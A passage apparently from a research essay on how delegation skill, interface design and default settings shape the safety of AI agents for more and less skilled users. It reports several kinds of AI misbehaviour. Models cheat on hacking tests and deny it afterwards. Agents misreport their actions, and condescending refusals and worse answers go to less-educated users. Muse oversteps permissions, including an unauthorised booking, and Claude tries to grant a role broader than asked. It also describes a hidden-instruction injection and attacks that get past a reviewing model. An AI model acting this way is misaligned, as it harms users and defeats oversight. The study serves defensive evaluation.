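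Free and paid plans are harder to compare than models. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT* that as of August free users could send unlimited text messages, but a message allowance does not determine which model replies. Levytam (2026) reports in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* that OpenAI began bringing a version of Sol to that tab in late November. If free users get that version, they may lose little on this measure compared with people who pay for Astra. But OpenAI tuned that version for chat, so Gray Swan's result for Sol may not apply to it exactly.

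Sharp and colleagues expect companies to offer cheap basic agents to attract users, and to charge more for better planning, more reliable performance or more tools. They also think a basic tier could be good enough for most everyday uses. They suggest tracking the difference between tiers by testing free and premium agents on the same tasks. These tests should use the product as customers receive it, because a company can change the model behind a free plan without changing the plan's name.

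Newer models do not necessarily cheat less. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often models broke the rules in its tests of hacking ability. It considers its figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for three successive OpenAI models, with 475 runs each. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. When asked afterwards, most of the models AISI tested did not admit doing anything wrong.

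The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's view that training techniques, "not just raw capability", substantially affect how much models cheat. The Gray Swan results fit this view. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5, and OpenAI's latest models hardly cheat on this benchmark, so developers can evidently reduce the problem quickly. But they have to work at it, and a company that focuses on other things can release a more capable model that is no more honest.

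Skill at delegating can partly make up for a badly behaved model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that instructions against cheating cut the cheating rate on a set of security tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%, though some models cheated more when told not to. A user who thinks to add such an instruction therefore often gets a safer agent than one who doesn't. If a model cheats in only 1% of runs without the instruction, adding it can make very little difference. If this holds for everyday tasks, whether the model behaves well matters most for people with weak delegation skill.

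### When the same model treats users differently

Two people using the same model may still get different answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* with three models of the time: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B. They placed a short description of an invented user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, about half on science and the rest on common misconceptions. Some descriptions suggested little education or imperfect English.

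All three models answered the questions on misconceptions less accurately when the user appeared less educated or was not a native speaker of English, and accuracy fell most when both were true. The differences were smaller on the science questions, where GPT-4's slight decline for less educated users could have been chance. Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. It sometimes told them that a question lay outside their experience, although it answered the same question correctly for others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

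They suggest that training on human ratings may be part of the cause. People who know little about a subject tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to give them worse answers. Bias against non-native speakers in the training text may also have contributed.

Developers have since replaced all three models several times, and the size of the effect varied even among those three, so these figures are not a reliable guide to agents in late 2026. The setup was also artificial, since real users rarely introduce themselves with a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the ones they invented were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results.

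However, the artificial part has since become more realistic. Poole-Dayan and colleagues were already concerned about ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts about a user between conversations. An agent with access to someone's email can learn far more about their schooling, job and command of English than a short biography would reveal. It needs some of this information to interpret vague requests. Someone who writes "cheap hotel near beach, no problem if change day" probably wants a refundable rate, and a good agent would infer that from the request and past trips. A worse agent could take the same clues to mean that this user won't mind a poor room or won't read the terms. A developer could test for this by giving its agent the same booking in fluent and in broken English, a few hundred times each, and comparing the rates it chose.

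## Which parts of delegation can an interface do for the user?

An interface can take over part of the user's work in delegating to an agent. It can have the agent ask clarifying questions, since an agent that infers what someone wants from their emails and past trips may get it wrong. It can also show a plan for approval, organise the record of a run, or collect evidence of the result. These features could make safety depend less on skill if they help people who would not have thought to set a limit or check a result themselves. However, most user studies of these features do not compare more and less skilled users, so the evidence about who benefits is weaker than the evidence about whether the features help.

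### Questions before the agent starts

Agents often guess when they should ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used setups, including Claude Code and Codex, on vague instructions for managing computer systems. The agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear, much like the agent told to "cancel my job". Signs that a mistake would do wide damage had only a weak effect. Developers can train agents to ask more often. In a test, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before acting on 85.6% of vague instructions.

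An interface can help users specify what they want by asking good questions. "Might your dates change?" is easy to answer, even for someone who would never have thought to request a refundable rate. But questions also affect how carefully people check the assistant's answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, finding a flat or arranging a group dinner. Half received a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement listed on the screen. In one, the user needed a smart lock within a week and had chosen to install it themselves, but the assistant recommended a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

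| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The questions made people more accepting of good and bad recommendations alike. People accepted faulty recommendations more often when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%, against 43% for other faults). Answering a question may make that part of the task feel settled, or a recommendation that matches a person's stated preference may look well considered. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

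Zheng and colleagues planted the same number of faults in both groups, but good questions should prevent some faults. At these acceptance rates, questions would have to prevent at least a quarter of faults for users to accept fewer overall. They may be able to do so for some kinds of fault but not others. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test without human users, estimated that clarification would raise task completion by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but would raise compliance with limits by only 4.5 points when a limit was unclear. Questions may therefore help an agent book a hotel more than they help it stay within budget.

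Asking more questions is not always better. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer did about as well on coding tasks as GPT-5 while asking an average of three questions instead of five. Extra questions often brought no improvement or made results worse. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, which added 9.5 steps to the average task. In five cases, the simulated user replied with a requirement that was not part of the task, and the agent followed it and never submitted anything. Real people might also invent an answer to a question they had no view on.

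Zheng and colleagues did not split their results by skill. Novices could gain more from being asked questions because they leave more unsaid. Questions might also do little harm to people who rarely check anything, since they have less checking to lose, but they could make careful checkers less careful.

### A structured interview

In a structured interview, the interface asks everyone about the same topics, whether or not their request seems vague. Project Deal interviewed every participant, so it can't show how much the interviews helped.

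The closest study comparing novices with experts concerns a shopping adviser, not an agent. In *I don't know anything about laptops!* (Schott, Hienert and colleagues, 2026), 251 people answered a chatbot's questions about how they would use a laptop and what display, memory, storage, processor and graphics they wanted. The chatbot recommended a specification for each part. Some participants saw only the technical details, while others also saw a label such as "mid-range", a plain explanation of what the part does, or both.

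The explanations helped novices, whose agreement that they had learned something rose from 2.9 out of 5 with technical details alone to 4.0 with labels and explanations. Experts' ratings rose only from 2.9 to 3.2, which could be chance. Labels without explanations did not help novices, presumably because calling memory "mid-range" means little to someone who doesn't know what memory does. The extra text did not appear to bother experts.

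These results concern what people felt they had learned, and participants rated their own expertise. The chatbot showed no actual laptops, so the study could not test whether novices would have bought better ones. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) says that AI agents often overestimate or underestimate what a user knows, and proposes that they ask about expertise before answering. Despite its limits, the laptop study suggests a simple alternative. If short explanations help novices and don't annoy experts, an agent could give them to everyone without working out who needs them.

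### Plans and dry runs

Some agents list the steps they plan to take and let the user edit the list. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. The agent handled six simulated tasks, including exchanging currency, booking a flight and setting an alarm. About half of the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps in its plans, and the rest had to accept them. Independently of this split, about half could correct the agent's actions as it carried out a plan.

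Letting users edit the plan helped with one flawed plan but made good ones worse. The plan for the currency exchange put two transactions into a single step, which made the agent skip one of them. The exchange failed for everyone who had to accept this plan, while 10 to 13% of those who could edit it succeeded. The three plans that started with a perfect quality score of 5 fell to averages between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. The alarm task succeeded for 75 to 82% of people who could edit the plan, compared with 89 to 95% of those who could not. Correcting the agent's actions during the run clearly helped with only one task, a trip to Japan, where success rose from about 5% to just over 20%.

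Most people also trusted the flawed currency plan. Among those who could not change it, 80 to 89% expected it to produce the correct outcome. Being able to edit plans made the work more demanding and did not make people better at telling which plans to trust. A current model would probably not make the same mistake, but its mistakes may be harder to see in a list of steps.

A dry run shows the user what a plan would do as well as what the agent intends. *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026) describes one for agents that drive around a simulated city. The software copies the city's current state, simulates up to four plans to the end of the day, and reports how late each would be and how much it would cost. It then recommends the cheapest plan that completes the day's tasks. The agent must run the dry run before it starts and again whenever events depart from the plan.

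A dry run of a hotel booking could fill in every form, stop before payment, and show the full price and cancellation terms. The user would then decide whether they wanted that result, which seems easier than judging whether the agent's steps were sensible. Other actions are harder to rehearse. For example, a copy of an inbox can't show how a stranger will answer an email. The driving test involved no human users, and there seems to be no user study of dry runs with agents.

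### Progress grouped by goal

During a run, an agent produces a long record of clicks, searches and messages. Showing less of it does not necessarily make it clearer. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), one participant built an interface that displayed only the names of actions, and then could not work out the agent's strategy or whether it was working. *AgentStepper* (2026), a tool for developers, has a language model condense each event into one sentence. This makes the record quicker to read, but the reader still has to connect the events to the goal.

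Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried organising the record around what the user had asked for. They first watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that controls a browser and displays its steps with summaries. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

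The researchers then designed a display that marks each requirement of the task with a tick, a question mark or a cross. Below the requirements it lists the agent's assumptions, and every entry links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Another 12 employees used both this display and the ordinary one to judge whether finished tasks were correct. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be chance. When they caught an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one.

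The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong. Participants who accepted a faulty result rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. With so few participants, the size of this effect is very uncertain. All of them had some experience with agents, so the study can't show whether the display would help novices more or mislead them more.

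### Evidence from outside the agent

The ticks in that display came from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick. This is a serious weakness because agents sometimes misreport their own actions, as Mittal and colleagues found. In the earlier observations of Magentic-UI, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although only two were in the cart.

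Better evidence comes from a source the agent can't rewrite, such as the shop's cart or a separate program that records every action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built an approval screen on such a program. In their example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse. The recording program tracks which data went into which file, so the screen can show that the attachment contains raw invoice rows.

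Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version of the screen, each judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's limits:

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
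| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. The two simplest screens also left out the user's original limits. Real users might remember those limits because they set them, so the benefit could be smaller for people judging their own agents.

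The statements on the screen were always correct in this study. In a separate test without people, the monitoring software detected 89.2% of forbidden actions, so a screen in real use would sometimes omit the problem. Users who relied on it might then be less suspicious than users with an ordinary prompt. Hossain and colleagues did not report results by skill. Their screen looks promising for novices because they don't have to reconstruct what happened from a log, but a 24% rate of mistaken approval is still high.

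### Adviser, coach or delegate

All these features assume that the user's review improves the result. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found a case where review may have made the result worse. In the study, 243 people bargained in groups of three over coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each. All three kinds ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could decline the help on any turn.

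| Mode | What the AI did | Players who preferred it | Change in the group's gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Suggested a move that the player could edit | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | Commented on the player's own move | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | Made the move, with no chance to veto it | 19% | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21% preferred no AI. The last column compares each mode with an earlier experiment in which groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the greatest possible gain. Only the delegate's improvement was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for testing three modes (p = 0.033 before, 0.10 after).

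People preferred the adviser because they wanted to keep control, but they often used that control to weaken its suggestions. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. About 70% of those who consulted the coach left their offer unchanged. In the adviser games, accepted offers that players made with AI help created about 20% more joint gain than offers they made alone.

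The delegate's offers may have created better trades for everyone, including players who didn't use it. In the delegate games, people who never let the AI make an offer gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier experiment, and slightly more than the people who did delegate. But they chose to decline its help, and may have been better bargainers. The difference could also be chance (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction). The adviser games had about as many accepted AI offers, yet players who declined the adviser's help did no better than those in the earlier experiment. This counts against the idea that good AI offers improve everyone's results. Players also couldn't see who was using AI, and might have bargained more defensively if they had known.

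The experiment favoured delegation in two ways. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took about 10 seconds to respond. The delay left less time to consider the adviser's or coach's reply, but it hardly mattered to players who had delegated the move. More importantly, the chips had fixed values, so the agent had exact information about what each player wanted. A person booking a hotel has to explain what they want, and reviewing the agent's choice lets them correct a misunderstanding.

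Zhu and colleagues did not test whether weaker bargainers gained more from any mode. They might have, since players who found the game more demanding earned less and were more likely to prefer some form of AI help. As a compromise, the researchers suggest a delegate that acts after a short delay unless the user objects. The delay would preserve some control but wouldn't protect a user who doesn't read the proposed action.

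### Does a plan help only people who can judge it?

Plans and explanations might help only people who know enough to judge them, while reassuring everyone else. There is good evidence that they can reassure people too much. Most participants trusted the currency plan that always failed, and the display with ticks raised confidence in wrong answers. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested early designs, people often justified accepting a wrong result by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable.

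The evidence is less clear on whether skilled people escape this effect. In a study by He and colleagues, participants with more self-rated experience of automated assistants trusted the agent more and were slightly worse at judging whether its results were correct (a correlation of −0.20). But the study did not measure participants' knowledge of the task, and someone who trades currencies might have spotted the missing transaction at once. It also did not test whether being able to edit plans helped experienced users more than others.

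How useful a display is to novices may depend on what they have to compare. In a pilot for the study of clarifying questions, 21 people each saw one recommendation that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its source. Six noticed the broken requirement and one noticed the factual error. Among the early designs that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, people recognised 65% of wrong results with a list of requirements and assumptions, but 39% with a flowchart of the agent's process. The designs came with different tasks, which may account for some of that gap. Still, both results suggest that people find it easier to compare an outcome with their own wishes than to evaluate a method, and novices know their own wishes, such as a budget, as well as experts do.

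A list of the agent's assumptions might remind users of a limit they never set, which a list of requirements can't do. For example, "I assumed you don't need to be able to cancel" would alert a person who had not thought about cancellation. Participants praised the assumptions, and two of the 12 used them to find errors. The list seems the most promising display feature for less skilled users, though so far only technology workers have tried it.

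Software can also make some of these comparisons without involving the user. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions instead of describing them on a screen, one agent's rate of forbidden outcomes fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed only slightly fewer harmless tasks. Blocking works even if nobody reads the screen, but the monitor can enforce only the limits that someone has set.

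## Which default settings protect people who never change them?

Many users will never set limits for an agent or its monitor to follow, so they get the defaults, the settings that apply when the user changes nothing. The choice of defaults therefore mainly affects the people least likely to choose their own settings. There seems to be no study of how agents' defaults affect more and less skilled users, so the best evidence on unequal effects comes from pension defaults.

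### What automatic enrolment did for savers

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed its 401(k) plan, a retirement account that employees pay into from their wages. Under the old rules, employees had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join, choose a contribution of 1% to 15% of their pay, and divide it among the available funds. The company automatically enrolled people hired from April 1998 onwards. They contributed 3% of their pay, all of it to a cautious money market fund, unless they opted out or chose something else.

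The study compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when both groups had been in the job for 3 to 15 months:

| Employees | In the plan when they had to sign up | In the plan when they joined automatically |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 86% |
| Lowest paid | 13% | 80% |
| Highest paid | 68% | 95% |
| Black | 22% | 81% |
| White | 43% | 88% |

The gap in participation between the highest and lowest paid fell from 55 percentage points to 15 without employees learning anything about pensions. The company did not assign people to the two systems at random, and it dropped a one-year waiting period when it introduced automatic enrolment. But Madrian and Shea found that the waiting period made almost no difference to how many people joined. They cite studies that linked financial education at work to a rise in participation of 8 to 12 points, and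 they put the long-run effect of automatic enrolment at about 25 points.

The default also kept people at a low contribution rate. Of the participants enrolled automatically, 76% contributed exactly 3% of their pay, a rate that only 11% of participants had picked when they had to choose. The average rate among participants fell from 7.4% to 4.4%. Much of that drop came from new savers who would otherwise have contributed nothing, but Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway at a different rate and ended up at 3% because of the default. The company added 50 cents for every dollar that longer-serving employees contributed, up to 6% of pay, so those who stayed at 3% received only half of the available match.

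With automatic enrolment, the average contribution across all new employees, including those who saved nothing, rose from roughly 2.7% of pay to 3.8%. That advantage might not last, because people who have to sign up keep joining over the years, usually at higher contribution rates. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes a later version of the paper, which mentions simulations in which automatic enrolment lowered total savings after only a few years.

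Low-paid employees were the most likely to keep the default settings. Among those earning less than $20,000, 74% kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, compared with 30% of those earning $70,000 to $79,000. In general, the groups that had been most likely to sign up under the old system were also the most likely to change the settings under the new one (a correlation of 0.94). Madrian and Shea think employees kept the defaults partly out of inertia and partly because they took them as advice from the company.

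If agents work the same way, less skilled users will benefit most from a protective default and be hurt most by a poor one. People may also take a company's default as its recommendation for them. The comparison is imperfect, because a pension default never interrupts anyone, while an agent's protections can interrupt someone several times an hour, which gives even passive people a reason to change them.

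### The defaults of three agents

Meta promotes Muse as an agent that anyone can use without technical experience. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are mainly for programming, but they show what other defaults are possible. The table draws on Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Anthropic's *Permission modes* (Claude Code as of late 2026), and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (Codex as of May 2026, which may since have changed). A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer that confines the agent's actions.

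| | Muse | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Has its own computer in Meta's cloud | Has a sandbox, separate from its approval settings | Works in a sandbox without network access |
| Review by a second model | On | On | Optional |
| Access to files and accounts | The user picks the apps, and whether Muse can only read email or also send it | The reviewing model trusts the project folder and treats other places as external | Usually the current project only |
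| Approval by the user | Before sensitive actions, such as an email or a purchase | Seldom, for example after repeated blocks | When Codex needs to go beyond the sandbox |

Isolation needs the least attention from the user. If an agent can't reach the folder with the family photos, it can't delete them, even if nobody is watching. Codex provides this protection by default. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. The users who most need a sandbox are probably the least likely to configure one. Muse runs on a separate computer, which protects the user's own machine from its mistakes, but not the email and shopping accounts the user connects to it.

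A user has to choose access settings well only once, at the start. Someone who lets Muse read email but not send it rules out a whole class of mistakes without having to watch for them. But someone who grants every permission during setup, to get it over with, loses that protection until they change the settings.

Approving purchases takes attention every time. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Muse has to ask before each purchase, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a card. The article also notes that the total can look plausible when the shoe size is wrong. An inattentive user will see a reasonable total and approve the order without opening it to check the size.

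Stripe gives Muse a single-use virtual card for shops that don't accept Stripe's Link wallet. The card works only for the purchase the user approved, which should stop a shop from charging more later, whether or not the user is paying attention. It doesn't prevent a wrong purchase that the user has approved. Walmart lets Muse shop under its own profile with a spending limit that the user sets, as KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping* describes. This limit will mostly protect people who were already thinking about limits, unless Walmart suggests a sensible figure.

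Users usually have to notice a mistake before they can undo it. Link's protections for Muse users include free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases, and even a careless shopper will notice that the wrong shoes have arrived. There is no such obvious sign when an agent has sent a tactless email or given out a home address, and neither can be taken back. Claude Code's reviewing model can detect unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that might discard them, which prevents some losses that the user would otherwise have to discover and repair.

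### When the stated default fails

A default protects people only if the product follows it. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports, from internal company posts, that Muse had got into encrypted personal messages and given made-up information about purchases. Waldvogel (2026) quotes the Reuters story on an employee who said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘An extreme privacy violation’* that Meta calls these isolated incidents.

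The posts can't show how often this happens, and the quoted passage does not explain how the booking got past the approval step. Muse may never have asked for approval, or it may have treated an earlier permission as covering the booking. Reuters concluded that Meta interprets users' permissions broadly. If so, a user could read the settings and choose sensibly, and the agent could still act with more autonomy than the user agreed to.

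Software outside the agent can enforce some defaults whatever the agent does. A single-use card should reject a second charge even if the agent concludes that its user wants one. A rule that the agent must interpret is weaker, as Summer Yue found when OpenClaw lost her instruction not to delete anything. The difference matters most for people who don't check, because they are unlikely to notice when a default fails.

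### How well a second model replaces the user's attention

A second model can review each action without the lapses that boredom causes in people. Anthropic tested its version, auto mode, on the same dangerous commands it had shown to paid testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Auto mode missed 116 commands, so also asking a person would have caught about one in twenty of those.

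Its performance also stayed the same over long sessions, while the testers' got worse. This consistency makes it promising for less skilled users, because the model reviews a command the same way whether it comes from a professional programmer or from someone who has no idea what it does. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode stopped it, whereas an approval prompt would have protected only a user who knew what that role allowed.

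Results from real use also favor auto mode but are harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. People chose their own settings, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. All of this evidence concerns coding and comes from the company that sells the product.

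Auto mode still misses a lot. The safety research organisation Apollo Research built attacks specifically to get past it, and 7% still succeeded after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace human review of sensitive operations, but a novice may not know which operations are sensitive.

Auto mode may also make it harder for users to specify what they want, because by default it encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. This most hurts people whose vague instructions make those questions necessary. The reviewing model can block a clearly destructive action, but it may allow competent work that the user didn't want.

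Codex has a similar reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, present it as an alternative to frequent approval prompts. Most of Codex's actions stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approves about 99% of the rest, which is close to the rate at which people approve prompts in Claude Code. Neither rate shows whether the few refusals fall on the right actions.

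Neither reviewer does much to prevent an order for shoes in the wrong size. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the kinds of action its reviewer should block, such as sending private data to untrusted destinations or doing damage that is hard to reverse. A shoe order from a normal shop looks like none of these, and only someone who knows the user's size can tell that it is a mistake.

### A wrong purchase in a hundred

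Limiting how much a mistake can cost protects users even when nobody detects the mistake in time. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 purchases for each of two users, and one purchase in each 100 is a £400 mistake. The attentive user catches 80% of such mistakes before paying, and the inattentive user catches 10%. A caught mistake costs nothing.

| | Attentive user | Inattentive user | Gap |
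|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing the mistake | 20% | 90% | 70 points |
| Expected loss with no limit | £80 | £360 | £280 |
| Expected loss if no mistake can cost more than £50 | £10 | £45 | £35 |

As with more reliable agents, the inattentive user still loses four and a half times as much as the attentive one, but the difference in pounds shrinks. To cut their loss to £45 through attention alone, the inattentive user would have to catch about 89% of mistakes, more than the attentive user does. A second model would have to stop seven out of every eight wrong purchases to do the same.

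The attentive user may also stop checking once the limit is in place. In this example, they would still lose less than before, £45 with the limit and no checking compared with £80 with checking and no limit. With a £100 limit, though, they would lose £90 if they stopped checking, which is more than before. A generous limit can therefore leave careful people worse off if it makes them careless, at least on these numbers.

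It is harder to say how a company would guarantee that no mistake costs more than £50. The simplest way is to stop the agent from spending more than £50, but then it can't buy a £400 fridge. Free returns would allow the purchase and still limit the loss, as long as the user notices the fridge is wrong before the return period ends. For hotels, the agent could choose refundable rates unless the user says otherwise. These rates cost a little more on every booking, and they don't help if the user realises only on arrival that the dates are wrong.

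A limit on each purchase also does not limit total spending. An agent stuck in a loop could make twenty £50 mistakes and lose £1,000 without exceeding the limit. A duplicate hotel booking like Muse's would also pass if each booking was within the limit. A useful default would also limit spending per day or month, which again requires no attention from the user.

### What protective defaults cost

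Protections block some things that people want. The payroll company Gusto uses auto mode, and about 10% of its sessions have included at least one blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but gives no figure for how many of the blocks were mistakes. After a block, the agent can often find another way to continue. A programmer can also read the reason for the block and work around it, while a novice may conclude that the agent can't do the job.

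As a rough guide, the limit in the worked example saves the attentive user £70 per 100 purchases and the inattentive user £315. If the blocked tasks and extra steps cost each of them £20 worth of time, both gain. If they cost £150, the inattentive user still gains, but the attentive user would be right to turn the limit off. This supports protections that are on by default but easy to change, provided that the people who turn them off are the ones who gain by doing so.

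In the pension plan, the people who changed the default were mostly the right ones, from groups that had been making active choices all along. In Claude Code, turning down protection became common. About half of command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, many of them so broad that the agent could run practically anything. A quarter of sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the default at the time as "purposefully conservative".

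A strict default can therefore protect people less than a moderate one. Suppose 40% of inattentive users turn off the £50 limit because it annoys them. Their average loss is then £171, because those who keep the limit lose £45 and the others lose £360. If only 5% turned off a £100 limit, the average loss would be about £104. These percentages are also invented, but companies could easily measure the real ones because they know who changes which setting.

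Safety also depends on what protection remains when people turn a setting off. Codex users once had to choose between frequent prompts and full access. OpenAI describes full access as removing the limits on both files and the network, so someone who was only tired of prompts lost the sandbox as well. A better design would let users turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action applies even when the user has bypassed everything else.

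Some people will find protective defaults condescending. A competent adult may reasonably want to spend £400 through an agent without a company's permission, and may resent a product designed for someone more careless. Letting users change the setting easily answers most of this objection when they risk only their own money, but it is a weaker answer when the agent can harm others. For example, Nick Davidov's agent deleted his wife's photos, and she had not agreed to any setting.

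Giving protective defaults only to people who seem to need them would be more condescending than giving them to everyone, and would probably not work well. In the used-car experiment, demographics, personality and experience together explained less than a fifth of the variation in results. A company that applied protective defaults only to people over 70 would annoy many capable users and miss many careless younger ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that language models sometimes refused questions or gave worse answers when a user seemed less educated. Using the same defaults for everyone avoids building a similar bias into the settings.

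The most serious objection is that restrictions fall hardest on the people who need the most help. If someone with poor eyesight finds online checkouts very difficult, an agent that compares trains and then hands over the payment page leaves them with the hardest part. Someone who can't manage the payment gets only a list of trains, and so benefits less from the agent than someone who can. China's main consumer agents all stop at payment, although 智械岛 attributes this to barriers between rival platforms and not to concern for users.

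In the pension study, automatic enrolment made participation much more equal but did not do the same for contributions. Among participants, the difference in average contribution between the oldest and youngest groups stayed at about 3.6 points of pay, and it nearly doubled as a proportion of what the youngest saved. Safe defaults could similarly make losses more equal while skilled users gain more by unlocking more of the agent's abilities. For people who struggle with checkouts, it would be better to let the agent complete purchases and make them easy to reverse.

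### Should autonomy grow with experience?

One compromise is to start everyone with tight limits and relax them as the user gains experience. Many people already do something like this for themselves, as shown by the growing share of Claude Code sessions that experienced users ran without manual approval. An agent could relax the limits automatically, for instance by raising the spending limit after 100 purchases without a reported mistake.

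That rule would mostly reward people who don't notice mistakes. In the worked example, 1% of purchases are wrong, and the attentive user catches 80% of those. If mistakes occur independently and people report every one they catch, the attentive user has a 45% chance of getting through 100 purchases without reporting anything, compared with 90% for the inattentive user. Inattentive users would therefore be twice as likely to qualify for the higher limit, where they could lose the most.

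A company could avoid this by testing attention directly. It could follow Anthropic's experiment, which changed only the text that the testers saw, so approving the dangerous command did no damage. A shopping agent could occasionally show an order with an obvious error, such as the wrong delivery city, and cancel it if the user approved. People who caught several of these would have shown some skill at checking. But the practice would annoy customers, and it would deceive them unless they had agreed to it. Skill at spotting a wrong city also may not carry over to spotting a non-refundable rate.

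Relaxing limits by task may be simpler than relaxing them by person. An agent could get more freedom with purchases that the shop will take back, and keep asking about payments to strangers, however experienced the user is. The company could also use its records of returns and disputes to learn which kinds of purchase go wrong, although mistakes that no customer noticed would be missing from those records too. This approach gives careful users less freedom than they could handle, but nobody has to judge how careful they are.

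Somebody has to decide when limits change, and companies have an interest in raising them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Zuckerberg also said demand had been so high that he had to get Stripe to raise credit limits. In China, 智械岛 cites an estimate by the investment bank CICC that commissions could make up about 76% of the potential revenue from personal agents in 2030. A company that earns money on each sale loses revenue whenever a limit stops a sale. Refunds and bad publicity are expensive, which gives the company reason to be cautious, but mistakes that customers never discover cost it little.

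At work, an administrator can choose the settings. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes settings that prevent the company's own staff from taking Codex out of its sandbox and require approval before Codex contacts unfamiliar websites. Organisations that use Claude Code under the privacy rules for American health care start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. People at home have no administrator, so when Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it decided for everyone who had never chosen a setting. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Anthropic's tests suggest that auto mode is a good default for most programmers, but it has published no comparable test with people who use those other apps to manage their email or shopping.

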